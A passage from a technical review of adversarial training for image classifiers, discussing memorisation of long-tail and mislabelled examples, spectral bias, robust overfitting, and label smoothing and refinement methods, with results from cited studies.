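Feldman's long-tail theory explains why removing hard images does not also improve clean accuracy. It treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as species of bird seen from different angles, a few of them common and most of them rare. Many of the rare ones appear only once in a training set. The network can't work out the labels of those examples from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise them to do well on similar images later.

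Some of these single examples are freaks that will never recur, and memorising them is useless. Others come from subpopulations that will turn up again in the test set. One example is not enough to tell which is which, so the best policy is to memorise them all. Feldman proves that, for any learning method,

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of single examples not fitted}\big]$$

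where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. For a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them costs about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The theory also covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common subpopulation, the network can learn the right label from similar images, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. If the image is the only one of its kind, the given label is still the best guess, so the network should memorise it.

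Feldman and Zhang tested this with standard training. They searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image that the network classified much more accurately when trained on that image. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some pairs are near-duplicates, which CIFAR-100 contains, but more than 80% of the pairs had influences below the level where duplicates dominate.

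On ImageNet, removing the 32% of images with the highest memorisation scores reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. MNIST, where the digits vary little, had only 35 pairs in which memorising a training image substantially improved accuracy on a test image. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets, so these measurements matter more than the theory's exact figures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps networks combine rare features.

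In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked whether memorising atypical images improves robustness as well as clean accuracy. They used Feldman and Zhang's scores to identify the atypical images in CIFAR-100, about 40% of the training set, and the test images that depend on them. They compared two checkpoints from one run of PGD training at 8/255.

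| Test images | Clean accuracy, most robust → most accurate checkpoint | Robust accuracy, same two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90.6% → 88.3% | 59.0% → 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% → 40.1% | 7.7% → 8.3% |
| All | 56.9% → 57.8% | 27.4% → 21.9% |

As the network memorised atypical training images, it became much better at recognising similar test images, as the long-tail theory predicts, but hardly better at recognising them under attack. One example of a rare kind may be enough to classify a similar image, but it does not show the network which changes to that image it should ignore. Meanwhile, the network's robust accuracy on typical images fell by eight points. This would explain why clean accuracy can hold steady or rise a little while robust accuracy falls, as Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

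Xu and colleagues also varied the number of atypical images in the training set. With none, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ended with 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all of them, it ended with 85% and 44%. Standard training showed no similar drop in accuracy on typical images.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a round plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to predict "plate" from apple-like features will do worse on apples. The plate's label is correct, so this is not label noise in the sense of Dong and colleagues, although the effect on apples is much the same as if someone had labelled an apple "plate". Xu and colleagues have some support for their hypothesis, since the network's internal representations of different classes became harder to tell apart as the share of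 atypical images grew. However, they did not test how much of the harm comes from images that resemble another class.

### Overfitting traced to images with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, report experiments that seem to contradict all this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and left out images according to their current loss. The network still overfitted when they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, just before overfitting normally starts, but not when they left out small-loss images from the beginning. They conclude that easily fitted images cause robust overfitting, because the attack on them has become too weak for the network to learn anything from them.

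Much of the disagreement comes from how a "small" loss is defined. Liu and colleagues average an image's loss over the whole run, whereas Yu, Han and colleagues use its current loss during training. A hard image has a large loss for a hundred epochs, and then the learning rate drops, the network memorises the image and its loss becomes small. The image now counts as easy by its current loss, although its average loss is still among the highest.

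Yu, Han and colleagues separated images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the overfitting came mainly from the second group. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who saw the network fitting these images late in training.

Their remedy fits the same interpretation. It raises the loss of any image whose loss falls below a threshold, which they set at 1.5 for CIFAR-10. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, so "small-loss" images include many that the network has only begun to fit. In effect, the method stops the network from fitting any image closely, whether hard or easy, much like the tolerance in Peng and Yang's regression theory.

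One version of the remedy perturbs the network's parameters in the direction that raises the loss on these images. Its final robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%, within half a point of its peak, compared with 42.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Another version multiplies the loss. It appeared just as robust under a 20-step PGD attack, with 56.9% accuracy, but fell to 26.9% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result greatly overstated its robustness.

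The experiment that removed large-loss images is harder to reconcile with the others, because dropping the hardest images at epoch 100 should have prevented overfitting if they were its only cause. Moderately hard images may be enough to sustain it. In the run by Liu and colleagues, the loss of the moderately hard group also fell quickly after the learning rate dropped, and Lee and colleagues gained only 1.6 points by removing a fifth of the training set. Overfitting would then depend on how many images the network still has to memorise when the learning rate drops, of which the hardest would be only the clearest examples.

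## Measurements of function frequency and spectral bias

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, may explain why networks memorise hard examples late in adversarial training. To fit a label that disagrees with the labels of similar images, a network must learn a function that varies rapidly. If this is why networks learn hard and mislabelled examples last, it may also help explain why robust overfitting starts late.

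Response frequency is how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes. Suppose we gradually blend one cat photograph into another and record the probability the network assigns to "cat" at each step. The response frequency along that path is low if the probability stays near 90%, and high if it swings several times between 90% and 20%.

### Why slow variation comes first

The simplest derivation uses the neural tangent kernel, which gives, for any two inputs, how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network this kernel hardly changes during training, so with a squared loss the whole course of learning has an exact solution. The errors on the training set separate into patterns, and each pattern shrinks at its own rate:

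$$r(t)=r(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Here r is the size of one pattern of error, t the number of training steps, η the learning rate and λ the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. With η = 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 shrinks to 0.7% of its original size after 50 steps. A pattern with λ = 0.01 is still at 95% by then and takes 5,000 steps to reach 0.7%.

Spectral bias follows if slowly varying patterns have the large eigenvalues. *Spectral methods* (2026) reports evidence that they do, but only for some network architectures. Spectral bias itself seems more general. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes it across many architectures and datasets, and adds that some high-frequency error often remains after the loss stops falling.

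For example, suppose the kernel is 1 between each of two similar images and itself, and 0.98 between the two. The average of their errors has an eigenvalue of 1.98, and the difference between their errors has an eigenvalue of 0.02. If the images have the same label, the network only has to correct the average, but if they have opposite labels, it has to correct the difference, which takes 99 times as long. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves more generally that, for wide networks, the smallest eigenvalue is proportional, within constant factors, to the distance between the two closest training inputs.

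### Label noise of different frequencies

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin et al., 2019) trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. Randomly perturbing the trained parameters worsened the fit to the high-frequency waves much more than the fit to the low-frequency ones.

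They then added noise of a chosen frequency to the labels, 0 and 1, of two MNIST digit classes. The noise oscillated as a function of the image vector's length. The network fitted low-frequency noise readily, and its error on held-out images with true labels grew with the strength of the noise. With high-frequency noise, the network learned the true labels first, so the held-out error dipped early and then rose as the network fitted the noise. Making the high-frequency noise stronger hardly changed the lowest held-out error.

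Early stopping therefore removes most of the harm from high-frequency label noise but does little against low-frequency noise. This may help to separate the two harms of adversarial training, lower clean accuracy and robust overfitting. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the mismatch between inherited labels and the true label distribution varied smoothly with position. A network should learn such a mismatch early, so early stopping would not remove it. By contrast, a single attacked cat image that resembles the dog images around it is high-frequency noise, which the network should fit late, as in robust overfitting. Applying these results to adversarial training is an extrapolation, because Rahaman and colleagues used standard training and artificial noise. The smooth mismatch in the Gaussian example also left accuracy unchanged, so it does not by itself explain the loss of clean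 accuracy.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the method to CIFAR-10. They spread some of each label's weight evenly over all ten classes, varying the amount as a wave across the space of images. Networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones at all in 250 epochs. At an intermediate frequency, one network began to fit the noise at around epoch 150. Wider networks fitted a wave of a given frequency more readily.

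They also blended pairs of held-out images in 50 to 100 small steps and measured how the response of networks trained on ordinary labels varied along the way. On CIFAR-10, as training went on, the response varied more slowly between images of the same class and faster between images of different classes. The gap was wider in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training. On ImageNet, the response between classes also came to vary faster, but in some architectures the response within classes did too. Within classes, the response of a ResNet-50 varied fastest in those with very diverse images.

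An accurate classifier's output changes abruptly at the boundaries between classes and little elsewhere, so high response frequency is not a fault in itself. Abrupt changes are a problem when they occur around single training images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues left measurements of robust networks to future work.

### Two opposite labels on a line

A one-dimensional example shows how an attack radius raises the frequency a network needs. One training example, labelled +1, lies at position 0, and another, labelled −1, lies at position 1. A function that fits both must fall by 2 over a distance of 1, so its slope must be at least 2 in magnitude somewhere.

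Adversarial training requires each label to hold everywhere within ε of its example. The function must stay at +1 up to position ε and reach −1 by position 1 − ε, which leaves a distance of only 1 − 2ε for the fall. For two examples at distance D, the slope must reach at least

$$\frac{2}{D-2\varepsilon}$$

| Radius ε | Slope needed at distance 1 | Slope needed at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
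| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 |

Raising the radius from zero to 0.4 multiplies the slope by 5 for the close pair but by only 1.67 for the distant pair. At a radius of 0.5, the close pair's intervals meet, so no continuous function can fit both labels. The attack therefore makes fitting much harder for examples that already lie near an opposite label and has a much smaller effect on the rest.

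A mislabelled example is likely to be in this position, because it lies among correctly labelled images of its true class. The function has to drop to the wrong label and climb back on the other side. The same is true for a correctly labelled cat that looks like a dog. Spectral bias thus explains why a network fits both kinds of example late, but it can't be used to distinguish them. If training stops before the steep parts have formed, the network gives both examples their neighbours' label, which is right for the mislabelled image and wrong for the unusual cat. The high Lipschitz estimates that Liu and colleagues obtained after training on hard images are consistent with this explanation.

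If adversarial training fits a wrong label, it spreads the wrong answer over the whole interval within ε of the mislabelled point. An attacker can then reach the wrong answer from up to 2ε away instead of ε, and the model misclassifies new inputs inside the interval even without an attack.

Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes suggest that the effect on slopes is moderate in CIFAR-10. At the usual radius, the slope needed between the closest training images with different labels rises by about 41% in CIFAR-10 and almost triples in SVHN. Yet Rice and colleagues saw slightly less robust overfitting on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. The closest pair is evidently a poor predictor of how much a network will overfit, perhaps because we can infer little from it about typical or mislabelled images.

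### What happens when a network memorises wrong labels

In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) tracked memorisation and response frequency in the same training runs. They shuffled 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and trained networks in the standard way for 1,000 epochs. At each epoch they chose 500 images, moved each one a short distance back and forth in a random direction, and measured how much of the variation in the network's output was rapid.

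At first the test error fell quickly while the network still got the shuffled labels wrong. Then the network began to memorise them, the share of high frequencies rose rapidly, and the test error rose slowly. The share of high frequencies peaked at about the time the network was memorising shuffled labels fastest. Spectral bias predicts this sequence.

After the peak, however, the share of high frequencies declined and the test error fell again, although the network kept its memorised labels. A possible explanation comes from a smaller experiment, in which Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a network to separate two lines of points in three-dimensional space, with one point mislabelled. The network's response kept gaining high frequencies along the line that contained the mislabelled point, but it became flatter in a direction away from that line once the network had memorised the point.

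Dong and colleagues saw a similar second fall in robust test error after about 1,000 epochs of adversarial training. If wrong labels cause both falls, the response frequency of an adversarially trained network should also peak and then decline. Measuring it would be a useful but not decisive test, because memorising correctly labelled hard examples could produce the same curve.

Wrong labels can still do harm after the frequency declines. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson et al., 2022) measured how sharply the loss changes around individual training images. As network size or training length increased, sharpness rose and then fell, with the highest peaks around mislabelled images. Networks just large enough to fit the data fitted it sharply, while much larger ones had a smooth loss and predicted the wrong labels over large volumes around the mislabelled images.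 An attacker can reach a large wrong region at least as easily as a narrow spike, so a smooth response near a mislabelled image does not indicate robustness. This resembles the T-shaped regions in Paleka and Sanyal's example.

Hou and colleagues prove that narrow spikes can also greatly increase the error under attack in regression with noisy labels. They add a second kernel, which produces very narrow spikes, to the kernel of a wide network. With enough data, the resulting function fits every noisy label and still has an ordinary error close to zero, because the spikes take up almost no space. But an attacker can move an input onto a spike. With N training points in d dimensions, the squared error under attacks of size ε is at least proportional to log(Nεᵈ), so it keeps growing with more data, as Peng and Yang also found.

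Hou and colleagues also prove that a wide network reaches the best possible rate of error under attack if training stops at the right time. For a function of one variable with one degree of smoothness, that time grows as N^(2/3), where N is the number of training points, so eight times as much data allows four times as much training. In their simulations with one and five inputs, and on medical data with ten, the error under attack fell and then rose during training. These results all concern standard training. The lower bound also requires many training points within the attacker's reach, so, like Peng and Yang's earlier result, it is hard to apply to inputs as large as photographs.

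### High frequencies in adversarial training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training*, measured frequencies during adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they averaged the labels of the training images, giving the nearest ones the most weight. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the image's label and the remainder as the high-frequency part. For an image labelled "cat", the remainder for that class is 20 percentage points if the weighted average is 80% "cat", and 90 points if it is 10%. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the parts.

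Networks fitted the high-frequency part more slowly in adversarial training than in standard training. By this measure, the images with the largest high-frequency parts are those whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels, which should include mislabelled images and many hard ones. This is what we would expect if adversarial training makes networks fit such images later, and the slope example gives a reason for the delay. But Kim and colleagues report only totals over the whole dataset, so we cannot tell from their measurements which images caused the slowdown.

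They also offer a proof that networks learn low frequencies first in adversarial training. Let L_{>κ} be the part of the loss that comes from frequencies above a cutoff κ. With N training images and d numbers per image, they bound its gradient by

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_{>\kappa}\|\;\le\; C\,\max\{N,\,d^{\,d}\}\;\kappa^{-2s}$$

where C is a constant and s measures the smoothness of the network's activation function. For ReLU, the most common activation function, they take s to be 1, so doubling the cutoff divides the bound by four. High frequencies then contribute little to each training step.

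For photographs the bound is far too loose to be informative. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so d^d is about 10^10,713, and the cutoff must exceed roughly 10^5,357 before the bound falls to C. The bound also covers standard training, so it could not explain why adversarial training is slower, and the evidence for that slowdown comes from the measurement.

Kim and colleagues treat the slow learning of high frequencies as a problem to correct. Their network has several output layers that share all earlier layers. It multiplies each output layer's result by a wave of a different frequency, so the layer only has to learn a slowly varying function. The table compares this method with PGD training under AutoAttack, repeated to allow for the method's randomness.

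| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean / robust accuracy | Phase-shifted training, clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.3% / 47.3% | 86.2% / 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.7% / 54.7% | 88.8% / 59.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 68.6% / 33.0% | 69.2% / 35.6% |

Both kinds of accuracy improved when the network learned high frequencies sooner. If high frequencies were harmful because they come with memorisation, the network should have become less robust. The two findings are compatible if the method mainly helps the network form sharp boundaries between classes, which accurate networks need. However, Kim and colleagues did not measure where the extra high frequencies occurred.

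Their robustness figures should also be read with some caution, because the network's frequencies are chosen at random, which makes it harder to attack. ResNet-18's accuracy was 61.5% under PGD, 59.5% under an attack designed to cope with the randomness, and 52.1% under AutoAttack. With PGD training, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was only 3.5 points. The overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed began after epoch 100. The published accuracy curves cover fewer than 20 epochs, so they do not show whether learning high frequencies faster would make robust overfitting start earlier.

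### A kernel analysis of robust overfitting

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, use the neural tangent kernel to explain why robustness fades during long training. In standard training, every example's error shrinks according to the same training time t. In their solution for adversarial training, each example has its own clock:

$$\Xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{a_i(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

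where e^{a_i} is the factor by which the attack enlarges the error on example i. If the attack triples the error, the training step on that example is three times as large, and its clock runs three times as fast.

Two training examples that do not affect each other might each have an eigenvalue of 0.1, with adversarial training fitting one at the normal rate and the other three times as fast. At time 10, their errors have shrunk to 37% and 5% of their original size, so adversarial training has produced a different function from standard training. By time 100, both errors are practically zero and the two functions are practically the same. Fu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, adversarial training eventually produces the same function as standard training. Early stopping preserves robustness because it ends training while the different rates still affect the function.

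The argument shares with spectral bias the idea that different parts of the error shrink at different rates, and that stopping early helps because of what the network has not yet fitted. It does not depend on any labels being wrong.

The difference disappears largely because of how Fu and Wang model the attack. Their attack starts at the unaltered image and follows the gradient of the squared loss, which is proportional to the error there. Once the network fits the unaltered image exactly, the gradient is zero, the attack does not move, and adversarial training becomes standard training. A real PGD attack starts from a random point near the image, so it can still find errors after the network has fitted the image. Fu and Wang also replace the fixed perturbation radius with an adjustable attack speed, and take the attack's direction from the untrained network.

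Real networks do not fully return to the standard solution either. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy was still 48.6% at the end of training, whereas networks trained normally have almost no robust accuracy.

Fu and Wang tested the clocks more directly by tuning them. They built infinitely wide networks from part of a set of 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, then adjusted the clocks to reduce the loss on adversarial versions of the remaining images. The table gives robust accuracy for two designs at a perturbation size of 8/255.

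| Design | Ordinary width, adversarial training | Infinite width, fully fitted | Infinite width, tuned clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fully connected layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| Five convolutional layers | 11.12% | 1.65% | 23.48% |

Tuning the clocks recovers a good deal of robustness without changing any labels, which supports the idea that the timing of the fit matters. However, 23% is less than half of what ordinary adversarial training achieves with a ResNet-18 on the full dataset. The theory also keeps the kernel fixed, so the network can't learn new features. It therefore leaves out any part of robust overfitting that comes from changes in features, such as the loss of shared features that Wei and colleagues measured.

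### Fine detail in images

Image frequency describes how fine the detail in a picture is. A change in overall brightness has a low image frequency, and a pixel-sized checkerboard has a high one. A network may respond abruptly to a slight change in brightness, or very gradually to a checkerboard, so image frequency and response frequency don't determine each other.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich et al., 2021) restricted attacks to one image frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, standard networks were most vulnerable to fine patterns, and adversarially trained networks to coarse ones. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, coarse patterns worked better against both kinds of network. The common view that adversarial training makes networks rely more on coarse detail and less on fine detail therefore comes largely from results on CIFAR-10.

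The datasets also differ in how much their classes depend on coarse detail. When Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the coarsest frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet.

The image frequencies used in the training attack affect how much clean accuracy a network loses. On both ImageNet datasets, putting more of the attack into coarse patterns made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. With nine tenths of the weight on coarse patterns, though, robustness on ImageNet fell steeply because the attack put too little weight on the medium frequencies that matter there. On CIFAR-10, robustness also rose at first and then dropped. The nominal radius was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself determine the loss in clean accuracy. Wrong labels could still contribute to the loss, since coarse and fine patterns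 of the same size may affect people's judgements differently.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. They measured each network's reliance on coarse detail by removing fine detail from test images and recording how much of its accuracy remained. Across all 48, networks that relied more on coarse detail tended to have higher robust accuracy. Among the adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rose with this reliance up to a point and then fell, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell throughout as reliance increased.

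Relying too much on coarse detail is therefore correlated with worse results, even on the attacks that adversarial training is meant to resist. It may not be the cause, because the adversarially trained networks differed from one another only in the attack used to train them, and excessively strong attacks could explain the decline instead. The correlation does fit the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which robust networks stop using fine patterns that carry real information about the class.

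Response frequency and image frequency interact. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added label noise that varied along particular image patterns and found that, at the same response frequency, CIFAR-10 networks fitted the noise more readily along coarse patterns than along fine ones. They suggested several possible causes, including that natural images vary more in their coarse patterns, but did not determine which was responsible.

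### No joint measurement

No published study appears to measure memorisation, response frequency and the mismatch between inherited labels and attacked images in the same adversarial training run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu come closest, but they used standard training and randomly shuffled labels. Kim and colleagues measured frequencies in adversarial training without scoring memorisation or asking people what the attacked images showed. The link between wrong inherited labels, late memorisation and high response frequency is therefore inferred from separate experiments.

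*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) estimates how many independent directions the gradients from individual training examples occupy in a network's last layer. The number rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at about 29 with the original labels and 97 with 60% of the labels wrong. In a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, about 94 of the 100 images that contributed most to the peak were mislabelled. The method could help to find mislabelled images that a network is memorising, but Bathula and Joshi did not apply it to adversarial training, and it does not measure how rapidly the network's output changes between images.

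For a direct test, researchers could ask people to label attacked training images at several points in an adversarial training run. They could score memorisation by withholding images, as Lee and colleagues did, and measure high frequencies by sampling the network's output around each image, as Zhang, Xiong and Wu did. If wrong labels inherited from the original images drive robust overfitting, high frequencies should build up late in training mainly around images that people no longer assign to their original class. They should build up just as much around hard images whose labels people still accept if memorising hard examples is enough to cause robust overfitting.

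## Changing the target: smoothed and recalibrated labels

If attacks make inherited labels wrong, correcting those labels should improve the network. Under the label-noise account, the right training target is the true label distribution of the attacked image. If people would still call an attacked cat photograph a cat 90% of the time, the target should be 90% cat, with the other 10% on the classes they would name instead. A photograph that everyone still recognises as a cat should keep its hard label.

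Nobody knows this distribution for a photograph, so every method relies on a guess. The guess may be the same for all images or depend on how hard the image is to classify, what a network predicts, or how much the attacker has changed the image.

### The same smoothing for every image

Uniform label smoothing takes a fixed share r of the weight off the hard label y and spreads it equally over all K classes:

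$$\text{target} = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{K}$$

With ten classes and r = 0.1, smoothing gives every cat in the dataset a label of 91% "cat" and 1% for each other class. This is a poor estimate of the true label distribution. Most attacked CIFAR-10 images keep a recognisable class, so smoothing probably makes many of their labels less accurate. If an attacked cat now resembles a dog, smoothing still puts as much weight on "truck" as on "dog". Li, Yu and colleagues raise much the same objection, but they also prove that some mixture of the label and the uniform distribution reduces how much information about the labels the network's parameters store. A completely uniform target would reduce it too, even though it contains no information about the image, so the theorem does not show that a smoothed label is a better one.

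Dong, Xu and colleagues used uniform label smoothing in PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.7% to 49.0%, and the drop from that best accuracy to the accuracy at the end of training shrank from 5.9 points to 4.6. Lee and colleagues found almost no gain on CIFAR-10 and a loss of about one point on STL-10, which has larger images and only 5,000 labelled training examples.

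Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose when they smoothed the labels of only the hardest images and fell when they smoothed those of only easy ones. The label-noise account predicts this, because the one-hot labels of easy images should be nearly right. But the same result would also follow if smoothing works by discouraging memorisation, since a network can mostly fit easy images without memorising them.

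### More smoothing for harder images

Lee and colleagues turned this observation into a method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing. The weight on the label of image i is

$$c_i = 1-(1-c_{\min})\,s_i$$

where s_i is the image's difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and c_min is the weight that the hardest image keeps. The other classes share the rest equally. The researchers score difficulty on unaltered images over the first 90 epochs, then switch to the softened labels, ten epochs before the learning rate drops.

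On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set c_min to 0.5. The easiest image keeps its hard label, an image with difficulty 0.2 gets 90% on its label, and the hardest gets 50%, with about 5.6% on each of the other nine classes. The average weight on the label is 89.7%. They compared this with uniform smoothing at 90%, so the two methods soften labels by almost the same amount on average but distribute the softening differently across images. The table gives robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack after PGD training at 8/255.

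| Dataset | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Difficulty-proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its value with hard labels on all four datasets. The gain was smaller with TRADES on CIFAR-10, from 54.08% to 55.19%.

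Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that the best weight on each label is proportional to the strength of the robust evidence in the image. However, the quantity they minimise is linear in each weight, so the best weight lies at one end of the permitted range. It is either the full hard label or 50%, which in their two-class problem removes the label. The proof therefore supports dropping some images rather than softening their labels gradually, and only the experiments support the gradual scale.

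### Running averages of the network's predictions

Difficulty-proportional smoothing still treats all wrong classes alike, but a network's predictions can also indicate which class an image resembles. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and uses it as the label.

Dong, Xu and colleagues keep the hard label y in the loss and add a penalty for straying from the average:

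$$\bar p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar p_i + 0.1\,f(x_i), \qquad \text{loss}=\ell\big(f(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f(x_i')-\bar p_i\big\|^2$$

The weight w rises to 30 during training. Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction for an image is 60% cat. The hard label alone would pull the prediction towards 100%, but with w = 30 the loss is lowest at about 61%. The average moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest prediction at each epoch, so the prediction can still approach 100%, but slowly.

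The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. Dong, Xu and colleagues ran all of them with the same ResNet-18.

| Training target | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack), best → end | Clean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 47.74% → 41.84% | 84.82% |
| Uniform smoothing | 49.02% → 44.39% | 85.16% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% → 49.73% | 81.86% |
| Hard label with averaged-prediction penalty | 50.59% → 49.62% | 82.79% |

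Both running-average methods nearly eliminate robust overfitting, but they reduce clean accuracy by two to three points by the end of training. Dong, Xu and colleagues average predictions on the unaltered image x_i, so the attacked image gets a soft label that does not reflect how the attack changed it. This fits poorly with the label-noise account, in which the attack causes the label error. It does not refute that account, because adversarially trained networks make low-confidence predictions even on unaltered images, and those predictions may happen to suit the attacked ones.

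Li, Yu and colleagues use predictions on both versions of the image. Their self-guided label refinement sets

$$\text{target}_t = r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,y, \qquad \tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')\big]$$

They average over time because the network becomes more confident late in training even when it is wrong. Its earlier predictions are therefore better calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities are closer to how often it is right. They report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a gap of only 0.4 points between training and test. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) likewise found that more robust networks give smoother and better calibrated predictions, so they built soft labels from the network's own output in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*.

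Li, Yu and colleagues also offer evidence that the hard labels are noisy. In ordinary training with clean labels, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as the network fits its training set, but with many wrong labels it grows late in training. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, the gradient also grew, starting when the learning rate dropped and robust overfitting began. But difficult images with correct labels might cause the same growth, and so might the attack, which keeps changing the images the network has to fit. The researchers also estimated how much information the parameters store about the training data. This rose too, but the estimate covers the images as well as the labels.

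### The rectified model probability

Dong and colleagues derive their target from the label-noise account itself. They first train one network adversarially. Its prediction on an attacked image, after two corrections, becomes the target for a second network of the same design. They call this target the rectified model probability:

$$\text{target}(x') = \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

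Here z is the list of scores, or logits, that the first network assigns to the classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The interpolation weight λ is the fraction of the target that comes from the network, and the rest comes from the inherited label.

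This example uses an attacked image of a cat, three classes and invented logits of 2, 1.5 and −1. With T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, the values Dong and colleagues arrived at for CIFAR-10, these logits give the following target.

| Step | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Probabilities at T = 1.47 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Target after interpolation | 63% | 31% | 6% |

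Interpolation matters more when the attack has fooled the first network. If the attack swaps the logits for cat and dog, the network assigns 54% to dog and 39% to cat. Mixing in the inherited label gives 51% cat and 43% dog, so the original class has the highest probability again.

Dong and colleagues choose the T and λ that give the lowest average negative log-probability of the correct label on held-out validation images attacked with PGD. This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so if 70% of the images of some kind are cats, the best prediction is 70%. For this search, they replace the hard-label part of the target with the predictions of an overfitted network. Mixing in a validation image's own label would reduce the loss to zero at λ = 0, and the search would always return the hard label. An overfitted network is almost as confident as a hard label,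 but it can be wrong about images it has not seen.

They compared the result with ordinary PGD training and with the fixed values T = 2 and λ = 0.5 that earlier work had suggested. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Hard label | Fixed T and λ | T and λ from validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 48.76% → 46.33% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
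| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 25.77% → 23.58% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 17.86% → 17.18% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the drop shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the best robust accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%. The method worked about as well on larger networks. Combined with TRADES, it removed most of the drop but raised the best robust accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Its main practical drawback is the need to train the first network.

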